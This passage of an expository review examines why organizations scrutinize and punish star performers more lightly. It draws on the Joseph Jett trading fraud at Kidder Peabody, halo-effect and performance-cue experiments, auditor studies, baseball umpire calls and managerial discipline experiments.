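# Star-performer immunity and the halo effect in organizational oversight

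## What are star-performer immunity and the halo effect?

Star-performer immunity is the lighter scrutiny or punishment that an organization gives people because they perform well. In December 1993 the Wall Street firm Kidder, Peabody & Co. gave Joseph Jett, a government-bond trader, a bonus of $9.3 million and the title "Man of the Year". His supervisor, Edward Cerullo, had not looked at the details of his trades. Four months later the firm fired Jett and announced that about $350 million of its recorded profits did not exist. The dates and sums come from *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (1998), a ruling by a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets.

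One psychological explanation for such lapses is the halo effect, the tendency for a good impression of one quality to raise judgments of other, unrelated qualities. On this account, Cerullo saw large profits and assumed the man who made them was sound in other ways too. A less charitable explanation is that a manager in this position suspects a problem and prefers not to find out.

### Who counts as a star

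*Stargazing* (Call, Nyberg and Thatcher, 2015), a review of research on star employees, defines stars as employees with "disproportionately high and prolonged" performance, visibility and relevant social capital. "Disproportionately" means compared with peers, and "prolonged" excludes a salesperson who has one lucky quarter. Social capital means useful connections, such as clients who would follow the star to a competitor. *Let's Call a Star a Star* (Kehoe, Lepak and Bentley, 2018) instead sorts stars by task performance and outside status into "performance stars", "status stars" and, for those with both, "universal" stars. *Star Employees*, a later attempt to build a measuring scale, criticizes researchers' inconsistent definitions of stars and adds status to the three components in *Stargazing*.

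Research on how managers discipline stars has mostly used a narrow measure of stardom. Justice, Cohen and Hermanson (2018) point out in *Star Employee Occupational Fraud* that earlier studies dealt with top-producing salespeople, although a star may work in operations, finance or the executive suite. A sales ranking measures performance but omits most of the other qualities that make someone a star.

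In practice, managers also see only a measure of performance, which can be wrong. The SEC's *In the Matter of Orlando Joseph Jett* (2004), the full Commission's opinion on appeal, puts the reported 1993 profits of Jett's desk at $150.7 million, about 27% of the profits of a division with 700 employees and twelve trading desks. Jett was a star by every sign his supervisors were reading, but without the imaginary entries, his desk had lost about $47.5 million that year.

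### Scrutiny and sanction

An organization can favour a star in scrutiny, when it checks conduct before anyone knows of wrongdoing, and in sanctions, when it penalizes wrongdoing that is known. Sanctions range from a warning to dismissal.

Kidder failed to scrutinize Jett adequately. In its *Order Instituting Public Administrative Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing Remedial Sanctions* (1996), the SEC found that Cerullo had read certain management reports but not the trade tickets, and had not adequately investigated a rise in profits from about $32 million to about $150 million in a year. In its *Order Making Findings and Imposing Remedial Sanctions Against Melvin Mullin* (1996), it found that Mullin, Jett's previous supervisor, had also relied on summary reports and had not investigated profits about double the firm's previous best from that kind of trading. Both men settled without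 admitting or denying the findings. Cerullo also let Jett hold larger positions than Kidder's guidelines allowed other traders, at a time when Jett often exceeded his limits. But Kidder showed Jett no visible favour when it came to sanctions, and dismissed him within weeks of working out what he had done.

Light scrutiny makes a star's record look cleaner than the star's conduct. If an employee breaks the rules *m* times in a year and the firm's checks catch each breach with probability *q*, the employee's file will contain *q* × *m* breaches on average. As an invented example, suppose a star and an ordinary employee each break the rules four times, and the checks have a 50% chance of catching each of the ordinary employee's breaches but only a 10% chance of catching each of the star's. The ordinary employee's file will contain two breaches on average, and the star's will contain 0.4. If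 each catch is independent of the others, the chance of a spotless file is (1 − *q*)⁴, or about 6% for the ordinary employee and 66% for the star.

A manager who compares the two files will think the star is five times as well behaved, and may well decide that checking the star is a waste of effort. That lowers *q* further and makes the next year's file look even better. A clean file is evidence of good conduct only to the extent that bad conduct would have shown up in it. By the start of 1994, Jett had been making false entries for more than two years, but he had "outstanding" reviews, a promotion to head of the government desk and an award, the same file an honest trader with the same reported profits would have had.

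The arithmetic also complicates comparisons of punishment. If *s* is the chance that the firm punishes a breach it has caught, the chance that a breach is both caught and punished is *q* × *s*. A study that compares penalties for known offences measures only *s*, so it can find equal treatment even in a firm where stars almost never get caught. The star offences that surface despite light checking are also probably larger and more blatant, so penalties equal to everyone else's may still be somewhat lenient.

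### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He studied, among other material, ratings that US Army officers had given to aviators and other soldiers on separate qualities, including physique, intelligence, leadership and character. He used the correlation coefficient to measure how closely the ratings moved together. It is 0 when two ratings are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. For one group of three raters, physique correlated on average 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike thought such figures too high, and too similar to one another, for qualities that have so little in common. The officers seemed to have formed one opinion of each man and let it influence every rating. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, describes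 the same mechanism, in which a judge who likes a person rates him high on all favourable abilities, so the ratings of unrelated abilities end up correlated.

Thorndike's ratings do not prove a halo effect, however, because fit men may really have made somewhat better leaders, and he had no independent measure of the soldiers' qualities to compare with the ratings. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *The Halo Effect* that correlational studies do not show that the phenomenon exists, because correlations can arise even when neither judgment influences the other. A football player may like hearty men and admire brawn, while a drama student may like witty men and admire a lean look. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men lean, both students' ratings of likability and looks will correlate without any halo effect. Likewise, if managers give their best performers high marks for integrity,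 some of those marks may be deserved.

In an experiment, Nisbett and Wilson showed 118 University of Michigan students a seven-minute videotaped interview with a psychology lecturer, a French-speaking Belgian with a fairly strong accent in English. Half the students saw him play a warm teacher and half a cold one, answering the same questions. In the warm version, he encouraged discussion and said he found the give and take stimulating. In the cold version, he allowed little discussion and gave weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. The students then rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

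On an 8-point scale of liking, the lecturer scored 5.48 when he acted warm and 3.18 when he acted cold. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group divided about evenly on his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

The lecturer might have smiled more when he was being nice. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost identically in the two versions, ruling out smiling as an explanation. But the silent tapes couldn't show whether his accent thickened when he played the cold part, so the accent result is the least secure of the three.

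The experiment also had no neutral version, so it cannot separate how much warmth raised the ratings from how much coldness lowered them. The warm group split evenly on the accent, which suggests that coldness accounted for a good share of the difference. For star performers, the effect of warmth is the relevant one. The lecturer's case also differs from that of a trader like Jett in two ways. The students were judging matters of taste, where no answer is wrong, and the experiment varied the lecturer's charm rather than his results. Separate evidence is needed to show whether good results alone can improve people's view of conduct.

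Nisbett and Wilson's distinction between a weak and a strong form of the effect carries over better. In the weak form, a general impression fills in what the judge does not know, while in the strong form it changes how the judge sees even what can be observed directly. They took their results as support for the strong form. The weak form is enough for a manager to skip the checks on a star, because a manager who has seen little besides the profits is guessing about the conduct behind them. Excusing an offence when the manager already has the evidence requires the strong form, or a motive unrelated to the halo effect.

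### Honest misjudgment and knowing tolerance

A manager may also suspect or know that a star is breaking the rules and decide that the star is worth it. Justice and colleagues describe the manager as weighing the revenue the star brings in, the risk of losing it to a competitor, and the manager's own bonus, job and prospects against the loss from the offence, the chance that the employee will repeat it, and the trouble the manager will face if the tolerance comes out. Fear of exposure can also protect the star, because punishing an offence may bring it to light. Whether tolerating the offence benefits the organization is a separate question. This decision doesn't depend on misjudging the star's character, and the manager may even think badly of the star.

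A less clear case, between the honest believer and the conspirator, is the manager who has no particular suspicion and takes care not to form one. "Nobody wants to ask questions when people are making money," an unnamed Kidder employee said in The Independent's *Phantom trading scandal will cost GE dollars 350m*, a remark that fits this kind of manager better than the other two.

From outside, all of these look alike because each involves a star, a missing check and a late discovery. One way to tell them apart is to establish what the overseer knew and when. The SEC had to do this in Jett's case because he claimed that his supervisors had understood and condoned what he was doing. The answer depended on how the scheme worked. Traders at Kidder could enter an instruction to have the US central bank reassemble a government bond from its separated interest and principal payments. Such an exchange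 earns nothing, but Kidder's software treated it as a trade. If the trader set it for a future date, the software booked a profit immediately, then reduced that profit each day until it reached zero on the date set. Jett more than made up for these reductions by entering more and larger instructions, until the firm's books showed $264 million in profits where there were really $74.7 million in losses.

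The SEC found it "highly implausible" that numerous people at the firm had fully understood this and let the imaginary profits grow until they inevitably came to light. That argument is not conclusive by itself, since a manager who collects a bonus this year can still gain overall if the scheme collapses two years later. But the Commission had other evidence. Jett had told colleagues that his profits came from ordinary trading, and he admitted in April 1994 that he only "presumed" that Cerullo knew his approach. In March 1994 Cerullo, concerned that the previous two months' profits might reflect unacceptable risks, had also asked a subordinate to investigate Jett's trading, which someone knowingly sheltering a fraud would not usually do.

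An overseer's response to proof also helps show whether they honestly believed in the performer or tolerated the misconduct. An honest believer should change course when someone produces proof, as Kidder did, but a manager who already knew learns nothing new from it and so has no reason to act until outsiders find out. A history of complaints that led to no action therefore points towards tolerance, if the complaints were specific enough to believe.

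Experiments can separate the motives more cleanly by varying what the overseer stands to gain. If people with no stake in the star's output are just as lenient as the star's own manager, calculation cannot explain the leniency, and something like a halo probably does. If the leniency appears only when the overseer's bonus depends on the star, self-interest is a cause, although it may work by biasing the overseer's honest opinion. Hiding the employee's identity and results from the overseer should remove both kinds of favour at once, so this test can show that stars get special treatment but not why.

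Asking the managers is the easiest method but needs the most care, because even honest people are poor at reporting their own reasoning. When Nisbett and Wilson asked some of their students whether liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings of him, most said no. Students who had seen the cold version and were asked instead whether those other qualities had affected their liking said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. This was close to the reverse of what the experimenters had arranged. In a companion review, *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. This casts doubt on people's accounts of why they believed something, much more than on their accounts of whether they believed it. Cerullo testified that he did not know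 about Jett's scheme, and a tribunal can weigh that against documents and other witnesses. But even an honest supervisor's assurance that a trader's profits had no influence on how closely anyone checked the trades would be very weak evidence.

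## Does good performance make checkers less alert to trouble?

Nisbett and Wilson varied a lecturer's charm, but other psychologists since the 1970s have varied what people are told about performance. They tell people, falsely or at random, that a group or its leader performed well or badly, then ask them to describe how the group behaved. This information is called a performance cue. Because the cue doesn't depend on what the group did, any difference it produces in the descriptions must come from the cue itself.

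### False news about results

Barry Staw's *Attribution of the "Causes" of Performance*, a 1974 working paper published the following year, provided the model for later studies. According to Moody's *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias* (2005), 60 undergraduates worked in groups for 30 minutes on a "Financial Puzzle Task". Staw then told some groups that they had "done quite well" and others that they had "not done too well", regardless of their results. Members of the praised groups described themselves, their colleagues and the group more favourably, although they had not performed significantly better. Another 60 students, who only read and listened to a description of a group at work, showed the same pattern.

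Staw was criticizing how researchers in his own field interpreted surveys. When surveys linked high performance to cohesive groups, for instance, some researchers inferred that cohesion produced the performance. He argued that respondents may know how the group has done and describe it according to their own theories of what successful groups are like. A manager who assumes that a profitable trading desk must be well run is reasoning the same way.

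The students had known each other for only thirty minutes, though, and may have relied on the feedback because they had little else to go on. McElroy (1979), in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research*, raised this doubt and also objected that some of Staw's measures rested on a single question. McElroy and two colleagues had already repeated the experiment with groups that had a history together. They expected the effect to weaken, but it did not.

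One explanation for the effect is that people fill gaps in their memory with their idea of a typical good leader. Hansbrough and colleagues (2015, *The Leadership Quarterly*) point to studies in which people rated both leaders they knew and hypothetical ones. The answers clustered in the same way for both, which suggests that some of what people report about a real boss comes from this general idea. Another explanation is that students agree with the experimenter, who has just told them that the group was good. Martell, Guzzo and Willis (1995), in *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect*, tested this by having participants watch a work group, form their own opinion of its performance without being told how it had done, and then rate its behaviour. They concluded that the effect is not an artefact of pleasing the experimenter and is probably a systematic bias in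 how people respond.

Moody pooled 43 comparisons from this literature, covering 4,013 participants. On average, people who had received good news gave ratings 0.65 standard deviations higher than people who had received bad news (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.77). If the ratings follow a normal curve, the average person in the good-news group gave a higher rating than about 74% of the bad-news group.

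The gap was 0.98 when people gave overall evaluations and 0.52 when they reported specific behaviour, so asking what somebody did, rather than how good they were, removes about half of the bias. Some studies counted hits, which are reports of behaviour that occurred, and false alarms, which are reports of behaviour that did not. The cue shifted hits by 0.48 and false alarms by 0.50. Better memory would raise hits without raising false alarms, so a nearly equal shift in both looks more like a lower threshold for reporting a behaviour.

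The results on timing support the same conclusion. The gap was 0.55 when people heard the news before watching the group and 0.77 when they heard it afterwards, a difference that was not statistically reliable. News heard afterwards can't have changed what people noticed while watching. This matters for real managers, who often see the quarter's figures after the conduct that produced them.

Watching a leader closely may reduce the bias, but the evidence conflicts. According to Moody, a 1977 experiment found significant bias when people rated a leader without having observed any behaviour, while a 1978 experiment by Robert Lord and colleagues found that the cue had very little effect once people had seen plenty of relevant behaviour. But the average gap across the 29 videotape comparisons in Moody's pool was 0.69, no smaller than the 0.63 for written descriptions, so Lord's result does not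 seem typical.

None of these findings directly concern misconduct. The students mostly rated strangers in a laboratory, and nobody planted an offence in the videotape. The closest measure was ineffective behaviour, for which the gap was 0.40, compared with about 0.6 for effective behaviour. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it suggests that good results may inflate reports of merit more than they suppress reports of trouble. As with the warm and cold lecturer, the 0.65 compares good news with bad, so part of it may come from bad news lowering ratings.

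### Auditors and the clients they think well of

Auditors are a better test, because finding trouble is their job. Many begin by studying a client's business model and judging the threats to it, a step called strategic risk assessment. They then turn to individual accounts, such as inventory or the money that customers owe, and estimate the risk that each figure is wrong. A warning sign at this stage is a change in an account that does not fit what the auditor knows about the business. If a company's deliveries were flat last year but the money its customers owed rose by 40%, someone may have recorded sales that never took place.

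*The halo effect in business risk audits* tested whether the first stage dulls an auditor's response to such signs at the second. As O'Donnell and Schultz (2005) predicted, two laboratory experiments with experienced auditors found that those who had performed a strategic assessment were less likely than those who had not to adjust their risk ratings when an account moved in a way that did not fit. Auditors who had formed a favourable view of the client's strategic risks were also less likely to adjust than those with an unfavourable view. O'Donnell and Schultz attribute the effect to greater tolerance of the discrepancies, which is closer to excusing a warning sign than to overlooking one.

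The second result could have an innocent explanation. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that an account is wrong at a client with a sound strategy and a 20% chance at a client with a poor one. The auditor then finds a discrepancy that is three times as likely to appear if the account is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds of an error triple in both cases. The chance of an error rises by 9 percentage points, to about 14%, at the first client and by 23 points, to about 43%, at the second. A rational auditor would therefore also adjust less for the client with the better strategy, provided that a good strategy really does make that particular account more trustworthy. The first result is harder to explain this way, unless most of the assessments came out favourable.

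The one direct attempt at replication is too small to settle the matter. In a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, *Effects of Strategic Risk Assessment and Accountability on Audit judgments*, Wang (2006) gave a different audit case to 40 experienced auditors from two of the four largest international accounting firms. Wang varied whether the account balances fitted the rest of the information and whether the auditors were accountable for their judgments. Wang reports "no strong evidence" that performing the strategic analysis produced a halo effect. Accountability did not significantly change how the auditors' ratings of account risk responded to balances that did not fit.

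That does not show that the halo effect is absent. The four combinations of conditions had about ten auditors each, and even a comparison of 20 auditors with 20 others has only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as Moody's 0.65. Wang also did not vary whether auditors performed the strategic analysis, so the thesis did not repeat O'Donnell and Schultz's first comparison. It still gives some reason to doubt that their result holds for every client and every set of accounts.

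*Audit Partner Evaluation of Compensating Controls* (2010), a larger experiment with more senior people, had 90 audit partners judge a compensating control, which is a check that a company relies on to make up for a weakness elsewhere. When the partners knew of a serious weakness in an unrelated part of the company's controls, they wanted the compensating control to be more precise and wanted auditors to test it more. But the client's overall inherent risk, the risk of error before any controls operate, made no difference to their judgments. Bad news about one control therefore affected how partners judged another, but the results give no support to the halo account's claim that a good overall impression makes checkers less alert.

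A confident manner can also make auditors less alert, though apparently through a different mechanism. Jennifer Joe of the University of Delaware and her colleagues asked 67 senior auditors to audit an imaginary company that was either high-risk or low-risk. Its managers gave explanations that began either "I am absolutely certain" or "I suppose". Amble (2015) reports in *Pulling the wool over the auditors' eyes* that the auditors relied more on the confident managers, ran fewer tests and chose less reliable ones, but only when the company was high-risk. Joe prefers to explain this with ironic process theory, which holds that trying to ignore something keeps it in mind. On this account, auditors know they should discount a confident manner, and they try hardest to do so with risky clients. She argues that the result rules out the idea that they simply took confidence for competence, because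 a high-risk rating should already have warned them against doing so.

A simpler explanation may be that auditors already plan little testing for a low-risk company, so a confident manager has less to talk them out of. Under either explanation, the managers swayed the auditors by their manner, not by a record of success. The experiment therefore shows that professional checkers can be persuaded, but not that good performance persuades them.

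In the audit experiment most relevant to star performers, auditors did not rate companies run by a "superstar" chief executive as less risky than companies run by an ordinary one. But the descriptions probably did not make the two executives seem different enough, so the auditors may not have recognized the superstar as a star.

### Umpires and celebrated pitchers

Unlike auditors in laboratory studies, who judge invented companies, baseball umpires judge real performers. They do so thousands of times a season, and camera recordings show whether each call was right. When a batter does not swing at a pitch, the umpire immediately decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an imaginary box above home plate that runs roughly from the batter's knees to just below his chest. A pitch that passes through the zone is a strike, which helps the pitcher, and one that misses it is a "ball",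 which helps the batter.

In *Seeing Stars*, Kim and King (2014) compared umpires' calls with camera measurements for 756,848 pitches from the 2008 and 2009 Major League seasons. Umpires were wrong on 14.66% of them. Kim and King measured a pitcher's status by how often he had previously made the All-Star Game, an annual exhibition whose players are chosen by fans, other players and managers. They controlled for the distance of the pitch from the edge of the zone, the pitcher's experience, the state of the game and many other factors.

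| | No All-Star selections | Five selections |
|---|---|---|
| Pitches outside the zone that umpires called strikes | 12.8% | 14.9% |
| Pitches inside the zone that umpires called balls | 18.9% | 17.2% |

Both kinds of error moved in the star's favour. The first row amounts to about one extra undeserved strike for every 48 pitches outside the zone. On Moody's scale, the effect is about 0.1 standard deviations, far smaller than the 0.65 in the laboratory. Much of the difference is probably because umpires apply a physical standard to something they have just seen, while the students answered loose questions from memory.

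Kim and King matched pitches by location, umpire, type of pitch and the count of balls and strikes, in case stars had learned where each umpire's judgment is poor and were aiming there. In the matched sample, All-Stars still had 6.7% higher odds of getting an undeserved strike and 5.7% lower odds of losing a deserved one. The advantage belonged mainly to established stars. Pitchers with five or more All-Star selections had 24% higher odds of an undeserved strike, while those with a single selection did not differ reliably from pitchers with none.

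Self-interest is an unlikely explanation for the umpires' bias. Umpires don't share in a pitcher's success the way a manager shares in a trader's, and the league was using the cameras to monitor their accuracy. Kim and King argue that errors under those conditions reflect biased judgment rather than calculation. The advantage for high-status pitchers also didn't grow with larger crowds or in tenser moments, though it might have if umpires were trying to please the crowd. Nor can umpires skip the check, because they have to call every pitch the batter doesn't swing at. The bias therefore enters when they interpret what they see, which is Nisbett and Wilson's strong form of the halo effect.

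This may not be a halo effect in the strict sense, in which one good quality improves judgments of unrelated ones. All-Star status helped pitchers most when they also had a reputation for accuracy. Among wild pitchers, who miss the strike zone so often that about 15% of batters walk to first base, stars had no detectable advantage in undeserved strikes. A general halo effect should have helped them too. Umpires seem to expect accuracy from pitchers known to be accurate, and to see what they expect. The corresponding mistake in an office would be to overrate a top salesperson's next sales pitch. Trusting the same person's expense claims would mean inferring honesty from skill, which the umpire study does not test.

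Each undeserved strike raised the pitcher's team's chance of winning by about 0.3 percentage points and reduced the number of bases the batter gained. These small favours improve the statistics behind a pitcher's reputation, much as light checking improves a star employee's record.

### How much of the halo is real?

One objection to all this evidence, which also applied to Thorndike's study of army officers, is that good qualities may really go together. The false-feedback experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter assigns success regardless of merit, and the umpire study largely avoids it because a camera measures each pitch. Most organizations have ordinary performance ratings, which are still open to the objection.

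Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, tried to separate the real overlap from the error, using 90 years of studies that reported correlations between ratings of different aspects of job performance. If one supervisor rates both an employee's productivity and her teamwork, that supervisor's general opinion of her can push both ratings up. When two supervisors each give one of the ratings, neither one's private opinion can affect both. The extra correlation when the same person gives both ratings is therefore an estimate of halo.

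By this reckoning, halo inflated the correlations by 33% when supervisors did the rating and by 63% when colleagues did. If the true correlation between two qualities were 0.50, supervisors' ratings would show about 0.67 and colleagues' ratings about 0.82. After Viswesvaran's team removed halo and three other sources of error, a general factor, meaning a common tendency to do well or badly across the board, still accounted for 60% of the variance. So the connection supervisors see between one good quality and another is real, but they exaggerate it.

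Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, acknowledge that researchers have reached no consensus on what the general factor means or where it comes from, but they maintain that halo in individual raters' judgments can't explain all of it. The 60% also describes ratings after statistical correction, and the raw ratings in a personnel file are much noisier. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024), in *Selection tests work better than we think they do*, cite estimates that only about 20% to 30% of the variation in raw ratings reflects the person being rated. Much of the rest comes from the raters, including how generously they rate people and how they get on with that employee.

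Comparing raters removes the bias of a single supervisor but not bias that all of them share, which matters a good deal for stars. Foster and colleagues note that the part of a rating that seems to reflect the employee can include bias common to several supervisors. When everyone knows who brought in the most money last year, two supervisors may independently give that person higher marks for teamwork and judgment. Their agreement then looks like real merit, so the 33% is probably too low for a famous performer.

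## Do managers punish the same offence less when a star commits it?

Most experiments and workplace surveys suggest that managers punish stars more lightly than other employees for the same offence, but outsiders sometimes judge prominent people more harshly. Researchers usually study the question by giving managers a short written case about an employee who breaks a rule and asking what should happen to the employee. Each manager reads one version of the case, and the versions differ in how well the employee performs. Every manager is told about the offence, so lighter scrutiny of stars can't explain any difference in punishment.

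### Top sellers who mislead customers

Many of the older experiments deal with salespeople, whose results are easy to rank. They involved offences that helped the company, such as misleading a customer to get a better price. Sales managers tended to discipline a top seller more lightly than a poor one for the same conduct. In *Supervising Unethical Sales Force Behavior*, Bellizzi and Hasty (2003) looked for a way to prevent this.

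Bellizzi and Hasty tested whether managers would still be lenient with top sellers when company policy called the behaviour unacceptable, and when the seller had a pattern of such behaviour. Neither condition removed the leniency. In two follow-up experiments, they added a training programme meant to convey that senior management wanted discipline to depend on the severity of the act, and then a stronger policy that set the level of punishment in advance. Top sellers were still punished less severely, a tendency Bellizzi and Hasty call "apparently very strong".

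The most surprising of these results is that prescribing the punishment didn't work. A vague policy leaves a manager free to decide that a good seller deserves another chance, but a manager who departs from a written penalty can't claim to be unsure what the company wanted. But ignoring a policy in a written case has no consequences, while in a real company somebody in personnel or the legal department might notice.

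These experiments compared top sellers with poor ones, so it is unclear which group was treated unusually. If the normal response to an offence is a written warning, a manager who warns the top seller and fires the poor one hasn't favoured the star, and may have used the offence as an excuse to get rid of someone who wasn't selling much. Only a comparison with an average employee can show whether managers punish stars less than usual.

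Leniency toward stars is also less uniform than Bellizzi and Hasty's answer implies. In an earlier experiment with 246 sales managers, the seller's performance affected only some types of discipline. But the leniency doesn't seem to depend on how much harm the offence does. Justice and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Bellizzi in which the top seller received milder discipline than the low producer whether the consequences for the company were serious or slight.

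### Jewellery on the company card

Justice's team changed the offence from cheating on the company's behalf to stealing from it, and changed the comparison to one between a star and an average employee. They recruited 119 people online, all with a degree and at least a year of management experience. Each participant imagined being the operations manager of a specialty printing company and discovering that Chris, a team leader, had charged a personal purchase from an online jewellery store to a company credit card.

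In one version, Chris was a "star employee" who brought substantial value to the company and whose leadership had substantially increased the manager's bonus over the previous five years. In the other, Chris was an "average employee" who brought adequate value and had not directly contributed to the bonus. The purchase cost either $500 or $5,000. Participants estimated how most managers they had worked with would respond, from 0 ("Do Nothing") to 100 ("Terminate Chris"), and how likely those managers would be to tolerate what Chris had done.

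| | Star | Average employee |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discipline | 69.15 | 78.15 |
| Expected tolerance | 31.37 | 19.88 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Each was a little under 0.5 standard deviations, somewhat smaller than the 0.65 that Moody found for the effect of good news on ratings. Participants expected discipline of about 80 for the $5,000 purchase and 68 for the $500 one, a gap of 11 points. Being a star lowered the expected discipline by 9 points, almost as much as stealing $500 instead of $5,000.

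A score of 69 is still much closer to dismissal than to doing nothing. The participants expected a star to receive a lighter penalty, but hardly any can have expected a star to receive none.

Justice's team predicted that managers would favor stars less when the theft was large, because overlooking $5,000 is riskier for a manager than overlooking $500. They found no sign of this, but only about 30 managers received each of the four versions. That is far too few to detect a modest change in a 9-point gap, so the prediction may still be right.

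### "Other managers would, but I wouldn't"

The researchers also asked participants what they would do themselves. The participants' answers did not differ significantly between the star and the average employee, although they still said they would punish the larger theft more harshly. The managers evidently believed that other managers favour stars but that they themselves do not.

Justice's team attributed this to social desirability bias, the tendency to give survey answers that make the respondent look good. Participants who had read about a star claimed they would be stricter than most managers they had worked with, while those who had read about an average employee expected other managers to do much as they would themselves. Sales managers in an earlier survey had also claimed to be stricter than their peers.

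The participants claimed extra strictness only with the employee they were tempted to excuse. If they had merely thought themselves more upright than their colleagues, they should have claimed to be stricter with everyone. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could have adjusted their answers to make the two employees come out equal. But participants who read that Chris had been raising their bonus for five years could probably guess what the study was testing.

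On this reading, managers answer honestly when asked about other managers, because they can attribute their own inclinations to colleagues without embarrassment. Alternatively, managers may sincerely expect to be fair but be wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson's students were about their ratings. Or they may be right about themselves and share a common belief that bosses protect their stars, in which case the 9 points measure managers' reputation rather than their conduct.

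Some evidence supports the belief that managers punish stars less for the same offence. About half of the participants said they had seen one category of employee punished less than others for the same violation. But the question didn't mention stars, so the favoured category might have been senior staff or the boss's friends.

Justice's team also tried a statistical correction. They calculated the difference between each participant's answer about themselves and their answer about other managers, and included it in the analysis of the self-reports. Stardom then made a marginally significant difference to discipline and none to tolerance. This result adds very little, because the correction is built from the answers about other managers and so tends to bring their pattern back into the self-reports whether or not participants were hiding anything.

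The figures of 69 and 78 are therefore good evidence of what managers expect of one another, but weaker evidence of what they do. Data on real dismissals, such as the records of US financial advisers, avoid this problem but have others.

The experiment also doesn't separate the possible motives for leniency, because the star version of Chris both performed better and earned the manager bonus money. A manager might have been lenient out of admiration, self-interest or both. Justice's team included the bonus on purpose, because Bellizzi had suspected that knowing their own pay depended on their best sellers made sales managers lenient. Separating the motives would take a third version, in which Chris is a star whose work earns the manager no bonus.

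### What happens to the next offender

The second experiment looked at employees who commit the same offence after a star has. Another 108 managers imagined supervising seven warehouse managers at a maker of remote-controlled aeroplanes. One of the seven, an average employee called Terry, had charged a personal car repair to a warehouse expense account. A star warehouse manager had done the same thing earlier, and the chief executive had told the participant either to discipline the star or not to.

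Participants who had seen the star punished gave Terry an average of 73 on the discipline scale, compared with 48 among those who had seen the star let off. This 25-point difference is nearly three times the reduction for being a star in the first experiment, and this time the participants were describing what they would do themselves. They apparently felt less need to look strict when the chief executive had already set a precedent.

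Participants' answers about tolerance moved in the same direction, from 24 when the star had been punished to 45 when the star had been let off. This result is less robust, because the precedent made no significant difference when Justice and colleagues looked instead at how tolerant participants expected most other managers to be.

Justice's team conclude that leniency towards stars weakens a company's controls and may spread fraud. Their results show that precedent matters a great deal, but not that it matters who set it. The earlier offender was a star in every version, so nobody knows whether a pardon for another average employee would have helped Terry just as much. And because the chief executive granted the pardon, a manager who then goes easy on Terry may be following the boss's evident wishes.

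A more charitable view is that participants who let Terry off lightly were restoring equal treatment, though at a lower standard. Once the company has excused one person for charging a car repair, sacking the next person for the same thing is plainly unfair. If real managers behave this way, the leniency shown to a star may soon stop being a privilege, because the company ends up with a weaker rule for everybody.

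### Judging the act and promoting the person

A manager who favours a star may think the act wrong but excuse it anyway (calculated tolerance), or may come to believe it wasn't so wrong. The second is motivated moral reasoning, which means judging an act less wrong because one benefits from excusing it. It differs from a halo effect, which doesn't require the manager to gain anything.

Campbell, Welsh and Wang (2023), in *Above the Law?*, surveyed 587 employees and their 124 supervisors at a large American telecommunications company and found that supervisors judged the unethical acts of higher performers less punitively. A survey can't rule out that the high performers' acts were milder, or that supervisors knew of better excuses for them. Experiments can hold the act constant, and the team ran two, one with two samples of working adults and another that directly varied their proposed mechanisms.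 Across the three studies, they describe a "moral double standard".

They also found that bottom-line mentality, a fixation on results at the expense of other concerns, influenced how much weight supervisors gave their own moral disapproval when judging whether an employee was fit for promotion. Two supervisors may condemn a team leader's padded expenses equally firmly, yet one may block her promotion while the other recommends her.

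High performers could therefore benefit twice. Supervisors judge their misconduct less harshly, and a supervisor who cares only about results may then ignore whatever disapproval is left. A supervisor who leaves ethics out of promotion decisions does so for everyone, so the second benefit isn't really special treatment for stars, but it still favours them because the decision then depends on performance.

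Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Performance matters*, reached a similar conclusion. They surveyed hospital doctors at more than one point in time, then ran an experiment using written cases with a more varied group of people. Supervisors were generally unwilling to accept an employee who had behaved unethically, but they were more willing if the employee performed well. A related idea, moral disengagement, accounted for the difference. People who morally disengage suspend their usual standards by, for example, playing down the harm or giving the act a kinder name. As with the jewellery, good performance reduced the disapproval but did not remove it.

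Coworkers can also punish an offender informally by shutting them out. Matthew Quade of Baylor University and his colleagues studied this in three surveys and experiments with 1,040 people, including more than 300 pairs of supervisors and employees. Eckert (2016) reports in *Supervisors, coworkers tolerate unethical behavior when production is good* that unethical employees were more likely to be ostracized if they also performed badly. Quade's team suggest that someone who is both unethical and unproductive is especially hard to get along with, which leads to conflict and then exclusion.

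The organization's ethical culture made no difference to this pattern. Bellizzi and Hasty similarly found that policies and training did not change sales managers' behaviour. Like the sales experiments, Quade's study is weakened by comparing high performers with low ones, so its results may reflect colleagues' harshness towards weak performers as much as their leniency towards strong ones. The examples in Eckert's account are also fairly mild: wasting time, mismanaging resources and conflicts of interest.

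### Rule breakers in hockey and dice games

Good performers may also gain favour because they break rules, since a supervisor could take a little rule-breaking as a sign of dedication. Wakeman, Yang and Moore (2024), in *A (Bounded) Preference for Rule Breakers*, examined this in the National Hockey League, where referees send a player off the ice for two minutes for a minor offence and five for a major one. His team usually plays a man short until he returns. Coaches decide how long each player plays, so ice time is a good measure of their favour.

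In 213,850 player-game observations from six hockey seasons, players with more penalty minutes over the previous five games got more ice time in the next one. This held up to about nine penalty minutes, or roughly one minor offence a game, after which further penalties went with less ice time. The pattern did not appear for major offences, in the playoffs, after five straight wins, or among the most law-abiding fifth of players and of teams. Teams with more penalty minutes in a game were less likely to win it, so coaches weren't rewarding a winning tactic.

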